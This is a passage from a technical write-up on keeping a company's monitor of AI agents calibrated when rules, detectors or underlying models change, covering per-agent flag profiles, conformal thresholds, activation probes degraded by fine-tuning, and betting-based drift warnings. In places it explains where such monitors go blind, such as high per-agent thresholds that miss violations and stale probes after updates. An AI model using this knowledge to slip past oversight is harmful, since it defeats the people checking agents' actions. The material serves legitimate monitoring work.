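| Every detector's score on every action, and labels | The threshold and weights for a new combination of the same detectors |
| The same, with transcripts for relabelling | The threshold and weights under a new definition |

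The log should also record when each detector was inactive, the chance that each task would be reviewed, and the order in which the labels arrived. The order affects the final state of Fixed Share and the running threshold, but not the final weights of plain Hedge, which only adds up losses. For example, eight false alarms at the end of a replay can leave the threshold at 1 when the new rules take effect, while eight at the start would have little effect by then.

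## Per-agent profiles

The company can rebuild most of a per-agent profile from the same log. But a profile contains several kinds of record, and a rule revision affects each kind differently. Each profile also uses only one agent's data, so its numbers are based on far fewer tasks than the shared threshold is.

### The parts of a profile

The build agent's profile covers 200 tasks. It records which tools the agent used, how many actions it took and at what hours, and each detector's scores. It also includes the number of flags (6), the number of confirmed violations (1), and a threshold of 0.66 that applies only to this agent.

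| Part of the profile | New threshold or target | New combination of detectors | New definition of a violation | New consequence of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, action rates, timing | Keep | Keep | Keep | Collect new data |
| Each detector's scores | Keep | Keep | Keep, unless the detector reads the definition | Collect new data |
| Past flags | Recount | Recount | Keep, unless scores or threshold change | Collect new data |
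| Confirmed violations | Keep | Keep | Relabel | Collect new data |
| The agent's own threshold | Recompute | Recompute | Relabel, then recompute | Collect new data |

Raw counts keep their meaning when the rules change because they describe what the agent did, such as running 40 database queries last month. But they may lack information that a new rule needs. For example, the total number of files read doesn't show how many contained another project's credentials. If the monitor stops a task at the first flag, a lower threshold also ends more tasks early, so the agent's actions per task will fall even though the agent hasn't changed.

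An agent's flag count depends on the rules in force at the time as much as on the agent's behavior. Suppose two agents each do 200 equally harmless tasks, one while the false-alarm target was 5% and the other after the company lowered it to 2%. The first will have about ten flags and the second about four. A monitor that treats past flags as a sign of risk will then rate the first agent as riskier only because it worked under the old target. If the company logged the scores, it can apply the new threshold to both histories and recount the flags.

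A confirmed violation is valid only under the definition reviewers used, so when the definition changes, the company has to relabel the agent's record along with the calibration set. The count of confirmed violations also depends on how many of the agent's tasks reviewers read, so the profile should store how many they read and how they chose them.

### Old counts as evidence about new flags

Sometimes the company can't do a recount, because it kept only the totals or because it changed what happens after a flag. It then has to decide how much weight to give the old count of 6 flags in 200 tasks.

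The usual model for such counts is the *Beta-binomial*. The monitor flags each of the agent's tasks with some unknown probability, and a Beta(a, b) distribution describes what the company believes about that probability. It works like earlier experience of *a* flags and *b* tasks without one. Suppose the company starts every agent from a fleet prior of Beta(2, 98), which has a mean of 2% and is worth 100 tasks. After *x* flags in *n* tasks, the estimated rate is

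(a + x) / (a + b + n)

For the build agent this gives 8/300, or 2.7%, a little below its raw rate of 3%.

Now the rules change, and the monitor flags 5 of the agent's next 50 tasks. Clinical researchers face a similar choice when they reuse control patients from an earlier trial, and one of their tools is the *power prior*. It raises the likelihood of the old data to a power *w* between 0 and 1. For counts, as Bennett, White and colleagues (2021), in *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data*, show, this amounts to multiplying the old counts by *w*. The estimate becomes

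(2 + 6w + 5) / (100 + 200w + 50)

| Weight on the old tasks | Resulting distribution | Estimated flag rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full carry-over) | Beta(13, 337) | 3.7% | 1.0 points |
| 1/4 | Beta(8.5, 191.5) | 4.25% | 1.4 points |
| 0 (reset) | Beta(7, 143) | 4.7% | 1.7 points |

The three estimates are within a percentage point of each other, which is no more than the uncertainty in any of them. The fleet prior matters more. It also comes from the old rules, so they still affect an agent's estimate after a reset. If the new rules have doubled the fleet's average flag rate to 4%, the prior should be Beta(4, 96), which raises the estimate after a reset from 4.7% to 6%.

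### Choosing and checking the discount

*The Influence of Baseline Marijuana Use on Treatment of Cocaine Dependence*, a clinical study that reuses an earlier trial, gives two reasons for discounting old data. A very large old data set can overwhelm a small new one, and the two may come from different procedures. Only the second is a good reason on its own, according to a formula that Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives for the best weight. For a single rate, such as a flag rate, it is

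w = 1 / (1 + 2ND)

*N* is the number of old tasks, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new flag rates, which measures how different they are. If the rates are the same, *D* is zero and the old data should get full weight, no matter how many old tasks there are.

The formula gives the weight w that minimizes the sum of two sources of error in predicting new flags. Using the old data adds w(ND + ½), because the data pull the estimate toward the old rate and carry some sampling noise. Lowering their weight makes the estimate less precise, which adds ½ ln(1/w).

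The table applies it to an agent whose old flag rate was 3%.

| Flag rate under the new rules | Best weight for 200 old tasks | What they are worth | Best weight for 2,000 old tasks | What they are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1 | 200 tasks | 1 | 2,000 tasks |
| 4% | 0.64 | 128 tasks | 0.15 | 299 tasks |
| 5.6% | 0.25 | 49 tasks | 0.03 | 63 tasks |
| 10% | 0.06 | 13 tasks | 0.007 | 14 tasks |

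A quarter weight is therefore right for the build agent if the revision moved its rate from 3% to about 5.6%. After a larger change, even a very long history is worth only a handful of new tasks. These figures are rough because the formula assumes an initial prior with little weight, whereas the fleet prior is worth 100 tasks. But the weight doesn't need to be precise, since Reznik shows that using twice the best weight adds only about 0.15 to the total log loss over all the new tasks.

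The build agent's own data are not enough to determine how much to discount its old record. Suppose the company gives even odds that the old record applies in full or adds nothing to the fleet prior. Five flags in 50 tasks move those odds only to 55:45 in favor of the old record. This approach is a version of the robust mixture prior that Bennett and colleagues describe, with the fleet prior in place of a vague one. *From priors to performance* (2026) covers several such methods that learn the discount from the data, but so few tasks provide little information about it.

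The fleet has much more data, so the company can try several weights, predict every agent's next flags with each, and keep the weight that predicts best. It should also repeat any decision about an agent under different weights. *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* suggests this kind of sensitivity analysis for a fixed power. If the decision changes, for example because the build agent would face extra review at a weight of 0 but not at 1, someone should read the agent's transcripts.

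The chance of five or more flags in 50 tasks would be about 1.8% if the old record still applied in full and about 1.6% under the fleet prior alone, so a reset doesn't explain the five flags either. Comparing flag rates across agents can help explain them. If most agents show a similar rise, the revision is the likely cause and the company should refit the fleet prior. If only the build agent does, its work or its model may have changed.

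### A threshold for each agent

A shared threshold can concentrate false alarms on a few agents, as the Slack cases in AgentDojo suggested. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar problem in image recognition. With a 90% target, prediction sets included the right label 89.8% of the time overall, but the rate was 50.8% for water jugs and 99.2% for flamingos.

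The direct remedy is to calibrate each agent separately. The 5% limit then applies to that agent's harmless tasks, but calibration needs at least 19 of them per agent. The company has 199 for 40 agents, about five each, and would need 760. If an agent does 100 tasks a month and 2% are audited, getting 19 takes more than nine months.

Even then the threshold is unreliable, because it is the highest of only 19 scores. If tasks are independent, an agent's true false-alarm rate has a 13.5% chance (0.9¹⁹) of exceeding 10%, so about five of the 40 agents would exceed it. Requiring 95% confidence that each agent's rate is at most 5% raises the minimum to 59 tasks per agent, or 2,360 for the fleet.

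A revision can put an agent back below the minimum number of harmless tasks. If an agent has 20 and the token ban turns two of them into violations, the monitor stops flagging that agent. Lowering the target to 2% also stops the monitor from flagging any agent with fewer than 49 harmless tasks. The monitor therefore needs a shared threshold to fall back on.

Giving each agent its own threshold also creates a security risk. If an agent has always done slightly suspicious things that reviewers marked harmless, its threshold will be high, and the monitor will miss violations that it would have caught in another agent.

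### Borrowing from other agents

A compromise is to calibrate by group, for example with one threshold for build agents and another for agents that migrate databases. This is called *Mondrian* conformal prediction. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) explains that ordinary split conformal prediction has to be modified to give a guarantee for each category. The 19-task minimum then applies to each group. The guarantee covers the group's harmless tasks as a whole, so if ten agents do equal shares of the work, one could have a false-alarm rate of 50% while the other nine have none.

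*Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared shared and separate calibration of prediction intervals for the public quality scores of 50 AI agents, with a coverage target of 80%. Under shared calibration, the intervals contained the true score only 64.6% of the time for the 15 most volatile agents. Calibrating that group separately raised its coverage to 80.4% and made its intervals 22% wider. The paper's figures are not quite consistent, though. It also reports that shared calibration gave average coverage of 80.4% across all 50 agents and about 80% for the stable ones, but coverage of 64.6% for the volatile agents should pull the overall average below 80%. Separate calibration plausibly improves coverage for volatile agents, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

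Members of smaller groups are more alike, but each group has less data, and *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) warns that this makes the groups' thresholds unstable. Ding and colleagues group categories whose scores have similar distributions. They use part of the data to form the clusters, calibrate each cluster on the rest, and apply the shared threshold to categories too rare to place. The guarantee holds for each cluster, but *pintervals* (2026) notes that the possible shortfall for a single member depends on how similar the cluster's members are. If an agent's share of scores above any threshold differs from its cluster's by at most ε, its false-alarm rate is at most α + ε.

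Groups based on the agents' jobs remain valid when the combination of detectors changes, but groups based on scores or past flags can become obsolete because they are learned statistics.

A new agent has no labeled tasks. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) handles this case by treating the agents as exchangeable, along with the tasks within each agent. Its method, hierarchical conformal prediction, gives each of *K* known agents a weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among that agent's tasks. The remaining 1/(K + 1) represents the new agent and is assigned to an infinite score. In a fleet of 40 known agents, one with 1,000 of the 1,390 labeled tasks would supply 72% of an ordinary calibration set, but this method gives it a weight of only 1/41. The method also allows for correlation among one agent's tasks.

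For a 5% target, the method needs one harmless task from each of at least 19 agents, instead of 19 tasks from every agent. But the guarantee then covers only the first task of a randomly drawn new agent. It would still hold if the monitor flagged every task from one agent in 20 and none from the others.

The new agent will soon have a few labeled tasks, which Lee and colleagues' method can't use. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to use them. Suppose the agent has ten. The method picks a "donor" at random from the known agents with more than ten tasks and removes it from the calibration data. If the donor has 100 tasks, the method treats the new agent as also having 100, with 90 still to come. Five of the new agent's ten tasks help estimate its usual score. The other five join the calibration set, along with the 90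 missing tasks, which are given infinite scores.

The threshold can then reflect what is normal for each agent, but the guarantee still holds only on average across agents. It also requires that the number of tasks an agent has done be independent of its behavior. A company that suspends agents after several flags violates this condition, because its troublesome agents will have short histories.

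Another approach keeps the guarantee for one agent and uses other agents' data only in the score. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) does this by pulling each group's estimated mean toward the others. This narrowed the prediction sets when observations varied much more within groups than between them, but it didn't lower the minimum number of observations required.

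| Method | Harmless tasks needed for a 5% target | What the 5% limit covers |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for the fleet | 19 in total | All harmless tasks together |
| One threshold per group | 19 per group | The group's harmless tasks together |
| One threshold per agent | 19 per agent | That agent's harmless tasks |
| Hierarchical | One from each of 19 agents | The first task of a randomly drawn new agent |

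### When the model behind the name changes

All these methods assume that an agent's next task comes from the same source as its earlier ones. But "build agent" is only a name in a configuration file, and it stays the same when the company fine-tunes the underlying model or the provider replaces it. The profile kept under that name then describes a model that no longer runs.

Replaying the log can often repair a profile after a rule revision, but not after a model update, because the log holds only the old model's actions. The company should store the model version, instructions and tools with each profile, and start a new profile when any of them changes. The old profile can still serve as a discounted prior.

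If the threshold and the model change together, replay can help separate their effects. Suppose an agent's flag rate rises from 3% to 8% after both change on the same day. The company applies the new threshold to the old model's logged scores and gets a flag rate of 5%. The threshold then accounts for two of the five percentage points, and the new model or a change in the agent's work accounts for the other three.

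Updating a model can also change the scores of detectors that read its internal activations, even for identical text. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained simple probes on two small open models, froze the probes, and tested them after 12 kinds of model update. The probes looked for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information, and requests that a model should refuse. Some updates were *quantization*, which stores the model's weights at lower precision. The others were fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model.

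| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three families | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8–3.3% of tests | None |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the model | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The damage also depended on the probe. Large drops occurred in 57% of the tests of the private-information probe but only 8% of those of the refusal probe.

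Duan then predicted which probes would fail, using only information available before testing the updated model. For a family of updates absent from the training data, the predicted and actual damage had a rank correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best lookup table. For an unseen model, the advantage was only 0.03. A company can use the predictions to decide what to test first, but it would still need to run the tests.

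Most of the failures were repairable. Probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the information was still there in a different form. Another repair needs no labels. The company runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applies the frozen probe to the mapped activations. In a separate set of 216 tests, 111 needed repair, and this method worked in all 111 by Duan's standard, which was to recover at least half of the loss or bring the AUROC above 0.70. The company has to save the old model's activations before it loses access to that model.

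Even after the AUROC is repaired, the company has to recalibrate the threshold on harmless tasks done by the updated agent. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so if an update added 0.1 to every score, the AUROC would stay the same but the old threshold would produce more false alarms.

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) tried to make probes less sensitive to updates. They describe each activation by its angles to a fixed set of example activations, called anchors. With 300 anchors, every input becomes 300 numbers, whatever the size of the model. Their main version combines all of a model's layers, but the update tests used six.

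After fine-tuning on refusal data, ordinary probes lost 8.0 to 9.8 points of AUROC on a 3-billion-parameter model and 4.8 to 8.1 points on a 7-billion-parameter model. The anchored probes lost 3.3 to 4.2 points on the smaller model and 0.1 to 1.2 points on the larger one. Anchoring each layer separately was less reliable and usually did worse than an ordinary probe on the larger model.

The anchored probes can also move to a different model without new labels, but the results vary. On average, they kept at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC in each main group of tasks. But a probe that predicts whether mathematics answers are correct fell to 52.4% on GPT-OSS-20B, close to guessing, while a probe trained directly on that model reached about 78.5%. Bakker and Louizos also found larger losses at a fixed false-alarm rate than in AUROC. A company that switches to another model family therefore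 needs to test the old probe on labeled data before relying on it.

An adaptive threshold can respond to a model update that nobody announced. In the agent-evaluation study, a poster at an ICML 2026 workshop, Gao and colleagues used Gibbs and Candès's update rule. After a release of the coding agent Windsurf, the adaptive intervals widened by 35% within six hours and returned to normal over 48 hours. Fixed intervals missed more often. The adaptive intervals also widened on weekends and holidays, when there was less social media activity to measure, so widening alone doesn't show that a model has changed.

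Those forecasts received new data every hour. An agent that does 100 tasks a month under a 2% audit produces about two labels a month, so 48 updates would take two years. Its model would probably have changed again long before then.

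## Recalibrating, carrying state forward, or starting again

A company that gets two labels a month per agent can't wait for the monitor to relearn everything after a rule change. For each stored statistic, it has to choose among six main ways to handle the old value.

| Choice | When it fits | Data it needs | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | The revision changed nothing that went into the statistic | None | None |
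| Replay | Scores or the target changed, and the log has enough detail | Logged detector outputs and labels | Hours of computing |
| Relabel and recalibrate | The definition of a violation changed | Transcripts and reviewers | Days to weeks |
| Discount | The old data are still partly relevant, but nobody can recompute them | Old totals and some new outcomes | None, but the estimate is rough at first |
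| Reset | The old value describes something that no longer exists, such as a replaced model | A sensible starting value | As long as relearning takes |
| Run old and new rules side by side | The log can't show what will happen under the new rules | New labeled tasks, scored both ways | Until there are enough labels |

Recalibrating doesn't always help, even when it takes no extra effort. In *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025) trained simulated robots that asked an expert for help in unfamiliar states. As a robot improved, it should have needed less help. But rerunning the calibration redefined "unfamiliar" relative to the states the robot now visited, so the rate of questions stayed about the same. Firouzkouhi and colleagues therefore calibrated once and kept the threshold. Similarly,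 a company that recalibrates its monitor every month to flag 5% of harmless tasks will keep flagging 5% of them, however careful its agents become.

### Choose, then calibrate

In *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, Prasanjit Dubey and Xiaoming Huo study a question-answering service that its operators keep changing. The service's language model reads retrieved documents and scores a fixed list of candidate answers, with higher scores for worse fits. The service returns every answer that scores at or below a threshold. A *miss* is a returned set that omits the true answer. It most closely resembles a false alarm in the company's monitor, not a missed violation, because both errors occur when something that belonged below the threshold scores above it.

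The operators must choose the new configuration before they draw the labeled questions that set its threshold. Dubey and Huo simulated using the same questions to choose a configuration and to set its threshold. With a target miss rate of 10%, picking the best of five candidates raised the actual rate to 12.5%, and picking the best of 100 raised it to 15.9%. Calibrating the chosen candidate on fresh questions kept the rate at about 10%.

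They also replaced the service's 1.5-billion-parameter language model with a 0.5-billion-parameter one. With 100 fresh calibration questions scored by the new model, the miss rate averaged 9.9% over many redrawn sets, matching the 10/101 expected from the rank argument. When they calibrated the new model on the old model's scores, the miss rate was 16.4%.

The cause was a difference in scale. In one version of the test, the small model's own scores gave a threshold of 5.58. The large model's scores gave 4.92, which was too strict for the small model. In the opposite swap, the inherited threshold was too loose. This lowered the miss rate to 5.4%, compared with 7.5% after fresh calibration, but a looser threshold also lets in more wrong answers. A monitor with an outdated threshold that is too high can look good in the same way, because it raises few false alarms even though it misses more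 violations.

### Fresh labels while the old rules still run

Fresh calibration doesn't always require extra labels. Dubey and Huo let the old configuration keep serving while the new one scores the next *n* labeled questions in the background. Over 20 changes with 1,000 questions each, this cut the extra labels from 21,000 to 1,000, all for the first calibration. The new configuration can't take over until those questions are scored, though. The company's 40 agents do about 4,000 tasks a month, so a 2% audit would take at least two and a half months to find 199 harmless tasks. A 10% audit would take a little over two weeks.

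The operators have to fix the whole plan before the background run starts. If they stop the run as soon as the threshold looks convenient, they are again choosing after seeing the data. For the same reason, they can't use labels from before the decision to change the rules if those labels influenced it. The company could use its old tasks if the change were a ban that the legal department wrote without looking at any monitoring data, but not if it were a new combination rule that engineers chose because the old one had raised too many alarms.

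A background run also can't show how agents will respond to the new rules, such as permission to retry after a refusal. To find out, the company has to apply the new rules to a random share of live tasks.

### An error budget for every recalibration

The 9.9% is an average over calibration sets, so any particular threshold may do worse. Dubey and Huo therefore give each threshold a *certificate*, a statement that its true miss rate is at most a limit called the *allowance*. The company can do the same for false alarms. With its threshold at the 190th of 199 scores, it can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 7.8%. Gao's rule is the same calculation in reverse.

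Each certificate may be wrong by chance, and the chances add up. If operators recalibrate 100 times on independent data and accept a 5% risk each time, the probability that at least one certificate is wrong is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

If they instead divide a single 5% budget equally among the 100, it is 4.9%. (The 99.4% is less alarming than it sounds, because a wrong certificate usually understates the true rate only slightly.)

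Operators who don't know how many recalibrations they will need can give attempt *r* a share of 6/(π²r²) of the total budget. The shares never add up to more than the whole budget, however many attempts there are. The first attempt gets 61%, the fifth 2.4% and the hundredth 0.006%. Smaller shares mean looser allowances, as the table shows for a 10% target and a total budget of 2.5%.

| Attempt | Allowance with 100 calibration questions | Allowance with 1,000 |
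|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| 5 | 21.8% | 13.3% |
| 20 | 25.1% | 14.1% |
| 100 | 28.6% | 15.0% |

A company that expects many revisions should therefore collect large calibration sets. Discarded attempts also use up their shares, because otherwise the company could keep recalibrating until it got a result it liked. Going back to a configuration that already has a certificate uses no new share, as long as the traffic is still the kind the certificate covers.

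### Betting that the limit is wrong

A certificate describes the traffic at the time of calibration. To find out whether the limit still holds, Dubey and Huo imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on each new question that the service misses more often than its allowance *b*. After each question,

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(miss − b))

where *miss* is 1 or 0. The stake λ can be anything from 0 to 1/*b*, but the gambler must set it before the question arrives. When the wealth reaches 1/δ, the system warns its operators that the miss rate is too high. With δ = 2.5%, that happens at 40 units.

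Suppose the allowance is 10% and λ is 1/0.9. A miss then doubles the gambler's wealth, and a correct set reduces it by a ninth. If the true miss rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the game is fair. If the rate is 20%, the wealth tends to grow and typically takes about 83 questions to reach 40.

False warnings are rare because nobody can expect to profit from a fair or losing game. Suppose the gambler quits on reaching 40 units or at some deadline, whichever comes first. The expected wealth on quitting is at most the one unit the gambler started with. If *P* is the probability of reaching 40, the expected wealth is also at least 40*P*. So *P* is at most 1/40, or 2.5%, however late the deadline. This is *Ville's inequality*, and it means operators can check the wealth as often as they like.

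The game is fair only if the certificates are right. Assuming that they all are before applying the inequality can distort the odds, because operators may recalibrate in response to misses. Suppose the allowance is 10% and the operators issue a second certificate, with a 5% chance of being wrong, only if the first question isn't a miss. Among the cases where every certificate is right, the first question is a miss 10.5% of the time, which gives the gambler an edge.

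Dubey and Huo avoid this by tracking a second version of the wealth, which drops to zero as soon as a wrong certificate comes into force. The drop can only lower the expected wealth, so Ville's inequality applies to this version. The two versions differ only if some certificate is wrong, and the calibration budget covers the chance of that. With 2.5% for each budget, the chance of ever giving a false warning is at most 5%, however many revisions there are.

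### Why the gambler keeps the money

At a revision, the allowance changes but the wealth carries over. The alternative is to reset the wealth to one unit at each revision, but the operators would then have to divide the false-warning budget among the restarts to stay within it. In simulations, Dubey and Huo compared a process that never resets with two that do, one that gives each restart a smaller share of the budget than the last and one that gives equal shares to a number of restarts declared in advance. The simulated miss rate rose above the allowance partway through, and the table shows how often each method detected the increase.

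| Setting | Never reset | Restarts, shrinking shares | Restarts, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision every 100 questions, rate 4 points too high after 500 questions | 99.9% | 0.6% | 4.5% |
| Revision every 1,000, rate 4 points too high after 50,000 | 99.8% | 27.0% | 90.6% |
| Revision every 1,000, rate 8 points too high after 50,000 (and close to the allowance before) | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

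In the first setting, each new gambler sees about four extra misses before the operators discard the evidence. Giving every restart the full budget would make detection easier, but it caused false warnings in up to 68% of the streams that stayed exactly at the allowance.

Restarting is sometimes better. In the last setting, restarts detected the harmful change just as often and sooner, with median delays of 777 and 530 questions compared with 886 without restarting. They were faster mostly when the harmful change coincided with a revision. How the stakes are set also matters. A gambler who set them from the average of all past outcomes detected nothing after 50,000 quiet questions, because the long good record kept the stakes near zero. The never-reset process in the table avoids this by dividing its money among gamblers with different memories and starting dates.

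Dubey and Huo also replayed stored scores from a real language model on multiple-choice questions. All 210 streams with a harmful change of subject triggered a warning within 5,000 questions, and none of the 222 harmless or unchanged streams did. This was a fairly easy test, because no case had a miss rate between 0.6 and 2.3 points above its allowance, where detection is hardest. The streams were also repeated runs of far fewer distinct cases.

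The warnings can miss an outdated calibration. In the model swap, the outdated calibration's miss rate was 16.4%, above the 10% target but within the 17.5% allowance, so the warning would not have been expected to fire. Operators therefore can't skip fresh calibration and rely on the warnings instead.

### Updating a ranking instead of replacing it

Even random scores can meet a false-alarm target, so a monitor must also rank bad tasks above good ones. *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, the November 2026 robot study, tests whether a monitor should keep its learned ranking when conditions change.

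The monitor reads the internal activations of a robot's control policy. Two hidden layers, which stay frozen, turn these into features, and a last layer of 130 weights turns the features into a risk score. After every episode, the monitor chooses the last-layer weights θ that minimize

Σ 0.999^(age of episode) × (mean squared error on the episode) + a‖θ − θ₀‖²

apart from a tiny stabilizing term. The error is the gap between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for failure and 0 for success, and θ₀ is the original set of weights. The second term is the anchor. It keeps the new weights close to the old ones until enough outcomes suggest otherwise. Past outcomes fade very slowly, losing about 6% of their weight over 60 episodes.

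The researchers first tested this in simulation, on two versions of one robot policy. They ran 200 normal episodes, then changed conditions every 60 episodes by dimming the lights, recoloring objects, moving the camera or wearing down the gripper, without signaling the change to the monitor. They measured AUROC within a task, where 0.5 is chance. They designed the method on one set of tasks, locked its settings, and tested it once on five others.

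| Simulated test | Frozen monitor | Reset when a drift test fires | Updated last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten long tasks (the main test) | 0.707 | 0.656 | 0.736 |
| Ten goals in one kitchen | 0.698 | 0.672 | 0.748 |
| Published set of disturbances | 0.781 | 0.759 | 0.802 |
| Design tasks, new starting scenes | 0.719 | 0.671 | 0.752 |
| Design tasks, second version of the policy | 0.663 | 0.632 | 0.656 |

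Updating beat the frozen monitor on four of the five tests, though on the main test the 95% interval for the gain just reached zero. Resetting on detected drift did worse than the frozen monitor on all five.

They then replayed 434 recorded runs of four policies on real robot arms. Each stream began with 15 runs of one task, used to fit and calibrate the monitor, and later switched to another task or policy version without warning. The monitor always read activations from a policy fine-tuned for the current task, so a switch also changed the network that produced them.

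| Monitor | AUROC after the switch |
|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.536 |
| Reset when a drift test fires | 0.543 |
| Full reset at the true moment of the switch | 0.613 |
| Retrained on all past runs, every 20 runs | 0.625 |
| Carried forward and updated | 0.656 |

In the first ten runs after a switch, the updated monitor and the frozen monitor both scored 0.53. In runs 21 to 30, the updated monitor scored 0.71 and the frozen one scored 0.51.

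Some of these comparisons are stronger evidence than others. For three of the four policies, the researchers committed to a policy-by-policy comparison of the updated and frozen monitors before seeing the results. For the fourth, they committed the plan two hours after opening the result, and the figures here come from a later rerun. The pooled averages and the comparisons with the full reset and with retraining were exploratory. The updated monitor's gains over those two, 0.044 and 0.031, have 95% intervals above zero, but another data set could easily change the ranking of the methods.

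Updating also lowered performance on the original task, before any switch. The updated monitor scored 0.56, compared with 0.62 for the frozen one and 0.68 for another monitor trained in advance. Removing the anchor lowered AUROC on the real runs by 0.033, and making it ten times stronger cut the gain over the frozen monitor from 0.121 to 0.043.

The method needs plenty of labels. On the real runs, hiding half of the outcomes lowered AUROC by 0.060 and flipping a fifth of them lowered it by 0.036. A company that audits 2% of its tasks shouldn't expect similar gains from the same number of tasks.

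### A threshold that moves only after successes

The robot monitor's threshold moves only after successes, because only then can an alarm be false. In simulation, the target false-alarm rate was 10% and the average was 8.2–8.9%, depending on the test. It was 19–37% when lighting and objects changed together and failures became common.

The researchers also tried moving the threshold after every episode. The false-alarm rate fell to 0.5%, but the monitor flagged only 29% of failures, compared with 94% under the success-only rule. The every-episode rule counts correct alarms toward the 10% target, so it raises the threshold when many episodes fail.

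On the real robots, five calibration runs were too few to set a 10% threshold, so the recorded runs are evidence only about ranking.

### Why both results can be right

One study finds that an old threshold fails after a model swap, and the other finds that discarding old learning does harm. These findings are compatible because a change of scale can make a threshold invalid without changing the ranking. The ranking depends on which features are associated with failure. Some of those associations survive a change of task, and new outcomes can correct the rest.

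The gambler's wealth can also carry over, because it isn't measured in score units. Each bet compares an outcome with the allowance in force at the time, so a bet won last month is still evidence that the operators broke a promise last month.

Both studies replayed stored data, and neither changed what counts as an error. Changing that definition would be a particular problem for the robot monitor because it stores only running sums, not past episodes, and one of those sums contains the labels. Labels made under the old and new definitions would mix in that sum, and nobody could separate them. A company that keeps its transcripts can relabel them and rebuild the sum, which is a good reason to accept the larger log.

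### Noticing when adaptation has failed

The gambler can also bet on something other than the error rate. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, build on *conformal test martingales*, which bet that the data have changed. Each new score gets a p-value from its rank among earlier scores, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The gambler multiplies the wealth by

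1 + ε(p − 0.5)

where ε is −1, 0 or 1. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. The average over evenly spread p-values is 1, so Ville's inequality applies again, and the chance of ever reaching *c* times the starting wealth is at most 1/*c*.

An ordinary martingale of this kind also reacts to harmless changes. When Dubey and Huo altered scores in three ways that left every miss unchanged, the martingale gave a warning on 14%, 96% and 97% of the streams, while their own process gave one on 0.3%.

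Prinster and colleagues reduce such warnings by weighting the old scores to match the new mix of inputs. The weights are likelihood ratios, which a small classifier estimates as data arrive. If they account for the change, the p-values stay evenly spread and the gambler's wealth does not grow. It grows if the change is too large to correct or if the relationship between inputs and labels has changed. On images with mild corruption, the weighted version gave roughly a third as many unnecessary warnings as the ordinary one.

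A second martingale tracks only the inputs. It determines when the weighting should start and helps explain a warning. If both martingales react, the inputs have probably moved too far for the weights to correct. If only the main one reacts, similar inputs have probably started receiving different labels. The second case could arise at the company if reviewers began applying a new definition before anyone updated the calibration set, provided the main martingale's score measured the gap between the monitor's output and the reviewer's label.

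On three data sets where the labels changed, the weighted martingale took 121 to 183 examples on average to react, while a betting test that tracked the error rate directly took 514 to 985. But tracking the error rate worked better in Dubey and Huo's test of a small increase in misses, from 10% to 12.3%. A simple version of their process detected the increase in 60% of streams, compared with 34% for an ordinary martingale. A company with enough labels could run both kinds of monitor, investigating when the martingale gives a warning and acting when the error-rate monitor does.

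The 1/*c* limit assumes that the estimated weights are right, but Leong's experiments showed that they can easily collapse to equal values without any visible sign. The weighted martingale then becomes an ordinary one and should react if the scores have changed, so it could show a failure that the effective sample size does not show. After a deliberate revision, the company must also compute p-values from rescored calibration tasks, or the new scoring rule will look like drift.

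### A revision from start to finish

Suppose the company bans the use of another project's access token and, at the same time, starts letting agents try another route after the monitor stops them. The target false-alarm rate stays at 5%.

The company must enforce the ban before it has new calibration data, so from the first day a fixed rule sends every use of another project's credentials to review. Before anyone looks at new scores, the company writes down which versions of the detectors it will use, how it will set their weights, how many tasks it will review, and which rank will give the threshold. It expects at most ten recalibrations and allows 2.5% across all of them, so this one gets 0.25%. Another 2.5% covers false warnings from the betting process.

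Next, reviewers relabel the old calibration set, and 179 of the 199 tasks are still harmless. Engineers replay the expert weights with the new labels. The weights shift toward C, the credentials detector, and end at 25% for A, 30% for B and 45% for C. The score of the build task, now a violation, rises from 0.65 to 0.70. The 171st of the 179 rescored tasks gives a threshold of 0.58.

That threshold is provisional, because the same tasks helped set the weights and the old log contains no second attempts. The company therefore applies the new rules to a random quarter of its tickets for a month, about 1,000 tasks, and keeps all copies of a ticket in the same group. Reviewers read a random sample of 220 of these tasks and find that 180 are harmless and 40 are violations.

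Of the 180 harmless tasks, 27 score above 0.58, so the false-alarm rate in the trial is 15%. Replay could not have revealed this. The company sets the new threshold for all traffic at 0.66, the 172nd-lowest of the 180 scores. The higher threshold should also lead to fewer refusals and so fewer retries, which would lower the false-alarm rate a little further. The company checks this in the first audits after the rollout.

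Before the rollout, it checks each statistic that still depends on old data.

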